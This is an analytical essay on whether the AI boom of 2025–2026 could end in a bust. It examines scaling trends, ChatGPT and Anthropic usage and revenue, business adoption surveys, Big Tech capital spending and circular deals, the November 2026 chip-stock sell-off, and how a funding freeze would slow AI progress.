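Most of the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came from what companies did after the model had learned to predict text. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, a program scores the answers, and training makes successful approaches more likely. Companies used this to teach models to write out long chains of reasoning before answering, which takes more computing power for each question. This reasoning greatly improves the answers but, as OpenAI notes, does not change the loss on ordinary text.

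In Epoch AI's data, the best models without this kind of reasoning have gained about 6 points a year, compared with 14 for the best models overall since the first reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI also finds that progress on the index sped up by 90% in April 2024, around the time companies turned to reinforcement learning. A forecast based only on the 2020 and 2022 scaling laws would have been too low.

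Ord, who has written a series of essays on AI and computing power, expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", according to a 2026 discussion of the series on the Effective Altruism Forum. One reason to expect a slowdown is that companies started reinforcement learning on a small scale. Suppose a company spends 100 units of computing power on learning to predict text and 1 on reinforcement learning:

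1. Multiplying the reinforcement learning by ten raises the total from 101 to 110, which hardly anyone notices.
2. Multiplying it by ten again raises the total to 200.
3. A third time raises it to 1,100.

If each tenfold increase in scale brings a similar gain, the third increase costs a hundred times as much as the first. Longer reasoning has the same problem, because users notice when an answer costs ten times more. Progress could therefore slow even if every scaling curve continued to hold exactly.

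This argument is better than the one for a wall because it gives a mechanism and an approximate date. The evidence from 2026 points against it, but can't settle the matter before 2027 begins. The loss from ordinary training started falling faster just when reinforcement learning should have been getting expensive, so companies may have another route to progress. If Ord is right that this faster fall is an artefact, there is much less reason to think so.

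AI may also speed up its own development. In November, METR published a report on its 11-week investigation of Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. But Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that rising spending and other inputs appear to explain much of it. The disagreement matters because progress that depends on ever more spending would slow when the spending does.

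### Curves in the earlier booms

The contrast between old demonstrations and new measurements is too simple, because earlier forecasters also had trends to extend. Someone who extended the trend in computer chess ratings in 1980 would have expected a program to reach Kasparov's level around 1995, two years before Deep Blue beat him, whereas Simon's predicted date was thirty years early.

But nobody could have learned from the chess curve what a champion program would be good for. The young scientists who saw chess as the core of human intellect would have predicted the date of a champion program correctly, but wrongly expected it to match human intellect more broadly. Nobody could have used the curve to predict the collapse of the Lisp machine market in 1987 either.

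Speech researchers had something close to a scaling law, a trend that Roger Moore used to estimate how much audio perfect transcription would need. But the trend described only one family of methods, and the field was about to move to neural networks.

Forecasters used the growth of computing power to predict when human-level AI would arrive. That growth was real too, but their predictions also depended on a guess about how much computing power a brain needs and on the hope that suitable software would follow.

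The present boom differs from earlier ones in that its curves cover much more. A chess rating measured one skill, while the Epoch index combines many, and a language model that improves at predicting text tends to improve at translation, programming and mathematics together. But forecasters still have to guess how a score translates into a finished job, as forecasters in the 1970s had to guess what matching a brain would require.

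### How much of the discount goes

In judging whether models will keep getting better over the next year or two at tasks a computer can check, the recent trend deserves more weight than the history of AI booms that fizzled out. Such progress has continued through a change of method and several confident predictions of a plateau. Beyond about two years, the trend is a much weaker guide, because Ord's slowdown or another change of method could alter it.

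Predictable scaling gives little reason to trust promised dates for systems that must do an entire job, such as an automated researcher or a driverless taxi service in every city. Scaling curves predict scores, not whether a system can do the work, and carmakers missed their dates for driverless cars while image recognition and computing power were improving. A company that can name the measurement its date depends on deserves somewhat more trust than one that can't.

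Predictable progress from scaling does little to reduce the risk of a funding winter. The 18% to 30% chance that a winter begins within ten years is based on the record of funding and interest, which fell after 1987 while chess programs kept improving. Continued progress does make a technical disappointment like the one with expert systems less likely, but investors could still decide that models which improve every year don't earn enough.

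## Do mass use and revenue break the pattern?

Early AI had almost no paying customers and relied on research funding from ARPA and a few other public bodies. Large companies bought expert systems but spent little on them by today's standards. Phillips puts the expert systems industry's 1990 revenue at about $400 million, or roughly $1 billion in today's money. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took in that much every five or six days.

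### The public as a customer

OpenAI announces from time to time how many people use ChatGPT in a week. IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), a report on a Chinese technology site, collects these statements:

| Date | Weekly users |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | 100 million |
| December 2024 | 300 million |
| October 2025 | 800 million |
| February 2026 | More than 900 million |
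| August 2026 | More than 1 billion |
| September to October 2026 | 1.2 billion |

Outsiders can't check these numbers, and someone who asks one question a week counts as much as someone who works with ChatGPT all day. Growth also seems to have slowed in the autumn. An OpenAI manager quoted in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* said ChatGPT had been adding about 100 million users a month. At that pace it would have had about 1.4 billion by December, but OpenAI was still saying "more than 1.2 billion", though it may not have updated the figure.

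More than 100 million of these users pay, or about one in twelve. ПРАЙМ's *Число платных подписчиков ChatGPT превысило 100 миллионов* (2026), a Russian agency report, says this is twice as many as in February. But IT之家 notes that February's 50 million covered only individual subscribers, while the new figure includes business accounts, of which there were already more than 9 million. With business accounts included in both figures, the number of paying users grew by about 70%.

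### Revenue in leaks and in filings

OpenAI doesn't publish accounts, so most estimates of its revenue come from leaks. These are usually run rates, meaning the latest month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a full year. Axios cited unnamed sources for the figure in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (September 2026). Seven weeks earlier, press reports had put it at just over $40 billion. A rise that fast is hard to believe, and the two figures may measure different things.

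The evidence on Anthropic is much better, because it had to publish its accounts before selling shares to the public in November 2026. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) gives the revenue for three of the quarters below. The figure for early 2026 is the half-year total minus second-quarter revenue.

| Quarter | Revenue | Run rate |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | $1.4 billion | $6 billion |
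| January to March 2026 | $4.7 billion | $19 billion |
| April to June 2026 | $11.6 billion | $46 billion |
| July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion | $68 billion |

Anthropic's revenue was about twelve times as high as a year earlier, but its quarterly growth dropped from 144% to 47%. The company went from an operating profit of $974 million in the spring to a loss of $567 million in the summer. It blamed the loss mainly on the high price of computing power rented at short notice, and also on a $2 billion charge for matching its employees' donations.

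The accounts also show a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, but most of it was not a cash loss. Anthropic had borrowed through notes that convert into its shares. Those notes gained value as the company did, and accounting rules treat the increase as a loss. Mowshowitz calculates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year.

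### How many firms use AI

The US Census Bureau sends a survey to 200,000 businesses every two weeks. According to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, 17.3% of businesses said they used AI in November 2025, and 24.6% did by early October 2026. In September 2025, a chart based on earlier Census data had suggested that adoption by large companies was slowing. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, updated the chart and found steady growth in every size class. Between the two charts, however, the bureau stopped asking about AI use in producing goods or services and began asking about its use in any business function, so the two series can't be joined.

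Other surveys give much higher shares. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports a survey of people who had completed a Goldman Sachs training programme. *58 AI adoption statistics for enterprise leaders in 2026* (2026), by the software vendor Fullstory, summarises a survey by the consultancy McKinsey.

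| Survey | Who answered | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, all sizes | US businesses | 24.6% |
| Census Bureau, 250 or more employees | US businesses | 40.7% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Executives in the US, Britain, Germany and Australia | 69% |
| Goldman Sachs | 2,473 former participants in its programme | 86% |
| McKinsey | People in organisations of many kinds | Nearly 90% |

The Census figure is the best guide to the typical American business, which is small. The other figures better reflect firms that are large or already interested in AI. They also include light use. Only 15% of the businesses in the Goldman Sachs survey had fully integrated AI into their core operations.

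### What the use is worth

In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 37% of organisations said AI had improved their operating profit. Nearly nine in ten used AI regularly, and 44% were scaling it across the whole enterprise, up from 38% a year before. Most organisations that used AI had therefore not yet seen a gain in operating profit.

Yotzov and colleagues found even less. Nine in ten executives said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm in the past three years. Those three years began around the time ChatGPT came out, so for much of that period firms had only weak models or none. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, but forecasts about AI have a poor record.

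Executives' impressions are imprecise, and experiments inside firms show larger gains. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents whose employer introduced an AI assistant in stages, comparing agents who had it with those still waiting for it. The assistant suggested replies during customer chats. Agents who had it resolved 15% more issues an hour on average. Beginners gained the most, while the best agents became only slightly faster and their quality fell a little.

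A gain of that size can easily go unnoticed in a company's accounts. Support agents who resolve 15% more issues an hour need 13% fewer hours for the same work. If support makes up 5% of the company's costs, total costs fall by about 0.65%, before counting the cost of the AI.

Gains can also be lost between writing code and getting software to users. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang in which AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. Some loss is unavoidable because writing code is only part of making software. Suppose a release takes 100 hours, including 36 spent writing code. If programmers write code 2.8 times as fast, those 36 hours shrink to 13 and the release takes 77 hours, so the team can make 30% more releases.

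That example assumes the other 64 hours stay the same, but they may grow because somebody has to check what the AI wrote. In Fullstory's own survey of people who manage websites and apps, 80% said AI had increased the time they spend reviewing work. The missing downloads are a separate problem, since users have limited time for new software however fast it appears.

### Why a technology that works can spread slowly

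Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect results like these. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they distinguish the invention of a method from the development of products that use it, people's adoption of those products, and the reorganisation of work around them. Better models speed up invention. The pace of reorganisation depends on how fast people learn new skills and institutions change their rules, and it should be slow where mistakes are dangerous.

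Their main precedent is electricity. Electric motors worked from the start, but factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one large motor gained little. The gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work, which took decades.

One reason to think this boom is different is that people took up ChatGPT faster than any comparable product. The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* says Facebook took eight and a half years. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) says Facebook took only six, perhaps counting from 2006, when it opened to everyone instead of only students. ChatGPT was faster either way, though it started when billions of people already had a smartphone.

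Narayanan and Kapoor had answered an earlier version of this argument, which compared language models with personal computers. A personal computer was expensive, while trying a chatbot costs nothing, so the number of people who have tried one is a poor measure of use. They prefer to count hours. Yotzov and colleagues found that the executives they surveyed used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, less than a twentieth of a normal working week.

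Anthropic's revenue is the better reply. About 80% of it in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for each use, so it reflects work they gave the models. A laboratory that bought a Lisp machine for $100,000 in 1985 counted as a customer even if the machine then stood idle. Narayanan and Kapoor's account gives no reason to expect business use to grow twelvefold in a year.

But this use is concentrated. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO Filing Shows Customers Paying Over $1M A Year* (2026) reports that about 250 customers each paid Anthropic $10 million or more over twelve months, and about 11,900 paid $100,000 or more. A few thousand companies, many of them probably using AI to write software, can produce enormous revenue while most firms use it for an hour or two a week. Narayanan and Kapoor seem right so far about the typical firm, but less clearly right about the firms that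 spend the most.

### Do prices cover costs?

A product can attract a billion users if investors pay for it, but that use would end when the investors stopped paying. Anthropic's paying customers, however, cover the cost of serving them. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Herrera and Kahn, 2026) reports revenue of $16.28 billion for the first half of 2026 and $2.4 billion in costs for running the models that customers used. Fees to the cloud companies and other partners that resell Claude added at least $2.7 billion. Together these costs are less than a third of revenue.

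Anthropic also spent $9.7 billion on computing for research, or 60% of revenue. It could not simply stop doing this research. More than 80% of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. If customers keep moving to the newest model, research is closer to a running cost than an investment, and the margin is thin.

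Prices are also falling fast. Yeni Şafak cites figures from the research firm Morningstar in which the price of processing a given amount of text fell from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in 2026. A seller whose prices fall that much needs 34 times the volume to earn the same revenue. So far, growth in volume has more than offset the lower prices. Anthropic estimated that price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off its third-quarter revenue, which still rose by $5.4 billion.

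There are no comparable accounts for OpenAI. Eleven out of twelve ChatGPT users pay nothing but still use computing power, so OpenAI's margins are probably worse than Anthropic's.

### Are the customers spending the boom's own money?

Much of the demand for Lisp machines came from research laboratories that depended on DARPA funding, and something similar could be happening now. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026) reports that 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through those three companies, which also own part of Anthropic and supply its computers. Critics call such arrangements circular deals.

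This circular financing is more worrying for the suppliers than for Anthropic. When Amazon invests in Anthropic and Anthropic uses the money to rent Amazon's computers, Amazon records revenue that no outside customer paid for. But when a bank buys Claude through its Amazon account, the money comes from an outside customer, and Amazon only collects the payment, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. The 48% therefore describes how Anthropic sells Claude.

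Start-ups that buy Claude with venture capital and resell it in their own products are a better candidate for boom-funded demand. Their number is unknown because Anthropic doesn't name its largest customers. ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026) reports that the five largest accounted for about 25% of revenue from January to September 2026. Even if all five had depended on venture capital and failed at once, the latest quarter's revenue would have been about $12.7 billion, more than in the quarter before. Anthropic also relies less on a few customers than it did in 2025, when the two largest accounted for 12% of revenue each. But a crash would hurt more than five customers, and even profitable technology companies might cut their AI budgets if their shares fell.

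### How easily customers can leave

Anthropic's customers can mostly cut their use or cancel with little or no notice. Herrera and Kahn report that in June 2026 customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases, roughly eight weeks of revenue at the third quarter's pace. Anthropic has promised to spend about $900 billion, mostly on computing, over many years.

Some customers have already shown that they can switch. Yeni Şafak reports that open models, which anyone can download, rose from 13% of the text traffic on Vercel, a platform for software developers, in April 2026 to more than half in August. Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the money spent there. Developers seem to have moved bulk work to cheap models and kept paying for Anthropic's Claude where quality mattered.

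That summer, the government accidentally tested how much businesses depended on AI when it ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its top models, and Anthropic had to switch them off for everyone. Jan Karstens, an executive at the automation company Avantra, told ITPro that teams prepared for losing a supplier barely noticed, while everyone else had to scramble. In a poll that ITPro also cites, 47% of 500 American executives said their business would stop functioning properly if its main AI supplier disappeared overnight. Karstens's account and the poll are consistent if most firms depend on AI but only some have arranged a substitute.

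Easy switching is a serious risk for an AI company but close to harmless for AI as a whole, because a customer who leaves Claude for a cheaper model is still using AI. By contrast, companies that dropped expert systems in the 1980s mostly went back to people and ordinary software.

### Which busts mass use makes less likely

EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025) describes three ways for such a boom to end:

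- **Dashed expectations.** The technology helps some sectors but does little for the economy as a whole for years, and investment collapses.
- **A profitability bust.** The technology delivers, but competition passes most of the gains to its users, and investors lose.
- **A shake-out.** A few suppliers win, many fail, and the boom goes on.

Mass use is strong evidence against the most extreme form of disappointment, in which customers find that they can't use the product, as happened with expert-system shells. A billion people and thousands of large companies have already found that they can use AI, so a collapse of interest like the one after 1987 is now unlikely. If an AI winter is defined as a fall in both interest and funding, mass use also lowers the risk of one, and by more than better benchmark scores do.

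Mass use and revenue are much weaker evidence against the milder form of the pattern. Investors may have paid prices that assume gains across the economy by 2028, while surveys of profits and productivity suggest that most firms will take longer. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, AI could succeed as slowly as electricity did, and the companies selling it could run out of money first because their lease payments come due sooner.

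Mass use offers little protection against a profitability bust, because low prices are part of the reason AI is so widely used. Warren and Gildea note that in past busts companies built ahead of paying demand, whereas AI revenue now covers 143% of the yearly cost of the data centres in service. They estimate that revenue must grow by 64% a year, or about 13% a quarter, to cover the data centres committed for the next two years. Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth of 47% in the summer of 2026 was far above that, but two more slowdowns as sharp as the last one would bring it below 13%.

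A shake-out among AI companies looks likely whether or not use keeps growing, because customers can switch and the newest model takes most of the revenue. Even if OpenAI or Anthropic failed, people would keep most of what they use now. Yeni Şafak cites an Epoch AI estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months, and nobody can withdraw a model that thousands of companies have already downloaded.

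## Could the funding still collapse, and what would that stop?

Companies that have downloaded a model can keep using it whatever happens to its maker, but somebody has to pay to develop the next one. In AI's earlier booms, much of the money came from ARPA and a handful of other government agencies, where a few officials could end a line of research because they disliked the results or wanted the money for something else.

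Today most of the money comes from Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, which own the largest data centres. They pay with profits from shopping, software and advertising, and increasingly with borrowed money. Venture capital funds and other investors finance companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. As in the 1960s, only a few people could stop the boom, but they now run some of the world's most profitable companies.

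### Plans for 2026

Capital spending is money for things that last several years, which here means mostly chips and data centres. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, adds up what the four companies said they would spend in 2026:

| Company | Plan in January | Plan in October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | More than $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
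| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | More than $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

The four companies spent more than $210 billion between July and September, 84% more than a year earlier. Microsoft cut its planned spending by $5 billion in October, but only because outside suppliers were late delivering computing capacity. Huxiu puts the four companies' capital spending at 2.44% of American GDP. It also finds that total American investment in information equipment and software, at 5.37% of GDP, has passed its peak in the internet boom of 2000.

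### From profits to debt

Until recently the four companies could easily afford this. In the first nine months of 2025 their operations brought in $144 billion more than they spent on buildings and equipment. In the same months of 2026 their operations brought in $498 billion and they spent $496.7 billion, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026). Alphabet and Meta stopped buying back their own shares, which had cost them more than $66 billion a year earlier.

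The latest quarter was worse. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) includes Oracle and finds that the five companies spent $31.8 billion more than their operations brought in, and that only Microsoft covered its own spending.

Borrowing fills part of the gap. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle sold $218 billion of bonds in nine months, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). The largest cloud companies now issue 10% of the bonds sold by safe borrowers worldwide, up from less than 1% in 2024 (The Business Times' *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks*).

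If the four companies could no longer borrow, their spending would probably stop growing but not collapse. At the pace of the first nine months, their operations bring in about $660 billion a year, or roughly nine-tenths of what they plan to spend in 2026. They would have nothing left for dividends, though, and they could not come close to the $1.16 trillion that Bank of America thinks the big cloud companies might spend in 2027.

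Companies without such profits are more exposed, most clearly CoreWeave, which borrows heavily to build data centres that it rents out. SpaceX plans to raise its capital spending from $88 billion in 2026 to $278 billion in 2027, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times.

### Fourteen circular deals

In a circular deal, a company invests in a customer that promises to buy its products. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026), published by the International Monetary Fund in October 2026, summarises 14 such deals since 2023. They involved about $300 billion of investment in shares, $650 billion of debt and $1.4 trillion of promised purchases.

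A deal one-hundredth that size might work like this:

1. A cloud company buys $3 billion of shares in an AI start-up.
2. The deal brings in $6.5 billion of loans, some of which the cloud company guarantees.
3. The start-up promises to rent $14 billion of computing power from the cloud company over several years.
4. The cloud company tells its own investors to expect $14 billion of revenue.

Everybody gains if the start-up attracts enough paying customers, but if it doesn't, the cloud company loses money on the shares and guarantees at the same time as it loses revenue it had counted on. Financial Express' *$650 bn in debt, $1.4 tn in future revenue* (2026) notes that about $320 billion of the debt relates to the companies that received the investments. Some of it does not appear as ordinary borrowing in their accounts, so outsiders can't easily judge the risk.

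The IMF's view has changed quickly. In October 2025 its chief economist at the time said that companies were paying for the boom mainly with their own capital, so a fall in AI shares need not spread to the financial system (Realtid's *IMF*). A year later, Vamvakidis and Wu list an AI-driven fall in markets among their three main risks, though they do not predict one.

### The sell-off

Nvidia's shares and the Nasdaq, an American index dominated by technology companies, both reached records on 6 October 2026. By 20 November, Nvidia's shares had fallen 47.5%, the Nasdaq 17.9% and the broader S&P 500 index 11.6% (Bomey, 2026, *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*). Nvidia's shares fell 14% on 20 November alone, though the company had just reported strong demand for its chips and raised its revenue forecast.

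Anthropic went public the day before, in the largest stock market listing ever. Huxiu says it raised $81.3 billion, while Boursorama's *Les fluctuations brutales du marché de l'IA en novembre* gives $93.5 billion. The second figure is 15% higher, so it probably includes the extra shares that banks can usually sell after a listing. The shares cost $83, rose to $115.10 on the first day, and fell below $83 within a week.

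Prices then partly recovered. At the close on 1 December, Nvidia was about 34% below its record and Anthropic was at $110.76, according to *Wall Street ends higher as bruised AI trade steadies* (2026), a Reuters report reprinted in The Business Times. The Nasdaq was still almost 7% higher than at the start of the year. Two days later prices hardly moved, and Nvidia fell 0.8% after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified in the Senate (Nieuws.nl, *Wall Street sluit gemengd*, 2026).

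### Nvidia's troubles, data centres and interest rates

Nvidia had problems of its own. Huang resigned over a personal scandal in the second week of November, and on 20 November Reuters reported that American regulators were investigating the company's accounting. But the shares had started falling earlier. They lost 24.5% in November, according to 中财网's *AI可持续疑虑重创科技股 11月成18年最差* (2026). Together with their price on 1 December, this implies that at the end of October they were already about 15% below their record.

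Huang's return on 23 November offers a rough test. If the leadership crisis had been the main cause, his return should have calmed both shareholders and lenders. Nvidia's shares jumped, but two days later they had lost almost half the gain. Hindustan Times' *Wall Street Can’t Seem to Find Its Footing in the Chaos* reports that the extra interest lenders demand from companies barely changed on the day he returned, and that it kept rising for Oracle and SpaceX. CoreWeave's bonds, issued only in April, were trading at about 72 cents on the dollar.

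Lenders were evidently worried about the spending itself. So were many shareholders. Alphabet's shares had dropped 13% after its autumn results, which showed more cash going out than coming in. During November, however, investors punished the suppliers of data centres much more than the four big companies that buy from them. 聯合新聞網's *黃仁勳復職也沒用* gives these changes for most of the month:

| Company | Business | Share price |
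|---|---|---|
| Sandisk | Memory chips | Down nearly 50% |
| Nebius | Rents out computing power | Down 45% |
| Nvidia, Micron and Marvell | Chips | Each down more than 25% |
| CoreWeave | Rents out computing power | Down 22% |
| Alphabet | Search and cloud computing | Down 2.4% |
| Amazon and Meta | Shopping, advertising and cloud computing | Roughly unchanged |

We would expect this pattern if investors thought the big buyers would cut spending. A cut would reduce the chipmakers' revenue but leave Amazon or Meta with more cash. In Bank of America's November survey, reported by PYMNTS, 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the largest cloud companies to announce a cut within six months.

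Higher interest rates also hurt AI shares, because their value depends on profits many years away. At an interest rate of 5%, a profit of $100 in ten years is worth about $61 today. At 6%, it is worth about $56, or 9% less. Higher rates also make data centres more expensive to finance. In mid-November, traders put the chance of an American rate rise in December at 95.7%, according to Financial Express (2026).

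The chief market strategist of Man Group, an investment firm, told 聯合新聞網 that interest rates and the American midterm elections mattered more than Huang's exit. Voters had backed bans on new data centres, and the Democrats had won both houses of Congress, which made tighter regulation more likely. But the interest rate on ten-year American government debt fell about half a percentage point between its October peak and late November, while AI shares were dropping. Rates therefore explain little of the November fall, though they probably made it worse by raising the cost of debts that investors already doubted companies could repay.

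Some of the selling also came from hedge funds that had bought AI shares with borrowed money. They had to sell when prices dropped, largely regardless of their view of AI, and this pushed prices down further.

### A bust in chip shares

The autumn fall counts as a bust for the companies that make AI chips or rent out computing power, because their value fell steeply after a boom. They had only recently gained much of the value they lost. An index of chip companies had more than doubled between January and mid-June, and on 16 November it was still about 43% higher than at the start of the year.

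AI as a whole was not yet in a bust in early December. Amazon and Meta had held their value in November, and nobody had announced a large cut in spending. AI was even further from a winter, in which funding and interest stay low for years. Investors had just given Anthropic a record sum.

However, the evidence on spending predates the worst of the sell-off. The four companies published their latest plans in October. PYMNTS surveyed 180 technology executives at large American companies between May and July and found that none planned to cut their AI budget. The first good test will be the new plans that companies usually publish with their January results.

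A long fall in share prices could also reduce spending directly. Nvidia has invested in so many of its customers that some people call it the central bank of AI, and it can invest less in them if its own value drops. During the week of Huang's return, the rating agency S&P warned that it might lower Nvidia's credit rating.

### Money that moves instead of leaving

When one kind of AI disappoints, investors usually move their money to another. This is why funding for a single line of AI work could fall by more than half in 14 of the 84 comparisons Huxiu's compilers made, while total private investment in AI has not halved in any year since 2013.

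Funding for one part of AI can collapse while funding for another grows. Companies that make software for automating office work raised $5.1 billion in 2021, then averaged less than $700 million a year over the next two years. Funding for computer vision companies fell 67% after 2020. Meanwhile, funding for the companies that build the most advanced models rose from about $1.1 billion in 2022 to $93.1 billion in 2025 and $294.2 billion in the first eleven months of 2026. Funding can also recover, as it did for AI chip companies, which raised $900 million in 2023 and $15.4 billion in 2026.

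The figures for total private investment mostly cover ordinary venture capital. They miss much of the investment by Chinese state funds and exclude what Amazon and the others spend on their own data centres.

Investors will find it harder to move their money from one kind of AI to another next time, because most of it now depends on language models. In 2021 they spread their money over office software, driverless cars, medicine and chips, and AI received 35% of American venture capital. In 2026 it received 83%, and most of that went to models, computing power and applications, which would all suffer if language models disappointed. Driverless-car companies had a record year in 2026 and still raised only about a sixteenth as much as the model companies. The other kinds of AI could hardly absorb even half of the money if it left language models. The record of 84 comparisons is therefore good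 evidence that small failures don't spread, but it includes no failure of this size.

### What a freeze would do to progress

Funding speeds up AI progress mainly by paying for computing power. Researchers also find better methods, which let them train an equally good model with less computing. If the computing power used for training grows fivefold in a year and better methods cut the amount needed to a third, the effect is the same as using fifteen times as much computing power with the old methods. Effective compute is the amount of computing power multiplied by the gain from better methods.

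If budgets stopped growing, chips would still get cheaper, say by enough to provide 40% more computing power for the same money each year. Effective compute would then grow 1.4 × 3, or 4.2-fold, a year.

That is probably too optimistic, because researchers need computing power to test new methods. At 40% a year, computing power takes about 4.8 years to grow fivefold. If progress in methods slows to the same extent, a threefold gain in efficiency also takes about 4.8 years.

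| Case | Computing power per year | Efficiency per year | Effective compute per year | Time for one year's progress at the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budgets keep growing | 5 times | 3 times | 15 times | 1 year |
| Flat budgets, research unaffected | 1.4 times | 3 times | 4.2 times | 1.9 years |
| Flat budgets, research slows too | 1.4 times | 1.26 times | 1.8 times | 4.8 years |

The last row follows the reasoning of Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They assume that a model's time horizon depends on its effective compute, and that methods improve at a rate set by the computing power available for experiments. Time horizons and computing power both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. From this they derive that the two growth rates must be proportional, so halving the growth rate of computing power would also halve that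 of the time horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues tested part of this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family share the same training methods and differ mainly in computing power. Time horizons rose with computing power at similar rates in both families, over a roughly 10,000-fold range of computing power. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider this decisive, since they had only two families and the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models. They also estimated many of the time horizons from other benchmarks instead of measuring them.

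In one model, even a mild slowdown in the growth of computing power causes long delays in AI progress. The model uses OpenAI's own spending forecasts, in which that growth slows from about 2028. AI that can complete month-long tasks with a 50% success rate then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. AI that can complete them with an 80% success rate arrives seven years later than the trend suggests.

Their weakest assumption is that only computing power limits research. If AI systems can find better methods by thinking harder about fewer experiments, progress would slow much less. METR's finding that AI caused most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic is some evidence for this, though economists dispute it. The true effect of flat budgets probably lies in the wide range between the last two rows of the table.

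Progress might slow even if nobody withdrew any money. Epoch AI's *compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimated that OpenAI's stock of computing power was growing about 2.2-fold a year, while the amount used to train the best models was growing fivefold a year. A company can manage that for a while by giving training a larger share of its computers. If training starts with 10% of them, it needs 23% after one year and 52% after two, and in the third year it needs more computers than the company has. Epoch AI also expects investors to scale up in steps and check the returns each time, with each step taking longer as the projects get bigger.

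A funding collapse would hurt AI research more now than the collapse after 1987 did, because researchers no longer rely mainly on the kinds of computers that offices and households buy. A reader commenting on a post by Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, expects a burst bubble to slow AI much more than the dot-com crash slowed the internet, because the burst would also reduce the number of people joining the field.

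The damage would take time to appear, because companies would keep the chips they already had. If a company's stock of chips grew from 10 units to 22 last year, and it kept buying 12 a year, its stock would still grow by 55% in the first year and 35% in the second. Unneeded data centres would also push rents down, which would help any laboratory that still had cash. Anthropic's $81.3 billion would pay for about four years of research computing at the rate of early 2026, although its bills are rising quickly.

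If OpenAI or a smaller start-up ran short of money, it would probably cut experiments and large training runs first, because it can stop them within weeks and its customers would not notice at once. Epoch AI estimates that a very large data centre takes one to three years to build. If funding dried up at the end of 2026, computers could keep arriving until about 2029 unless buyers cancelled their orders, and the slowdown would be deepest after that.
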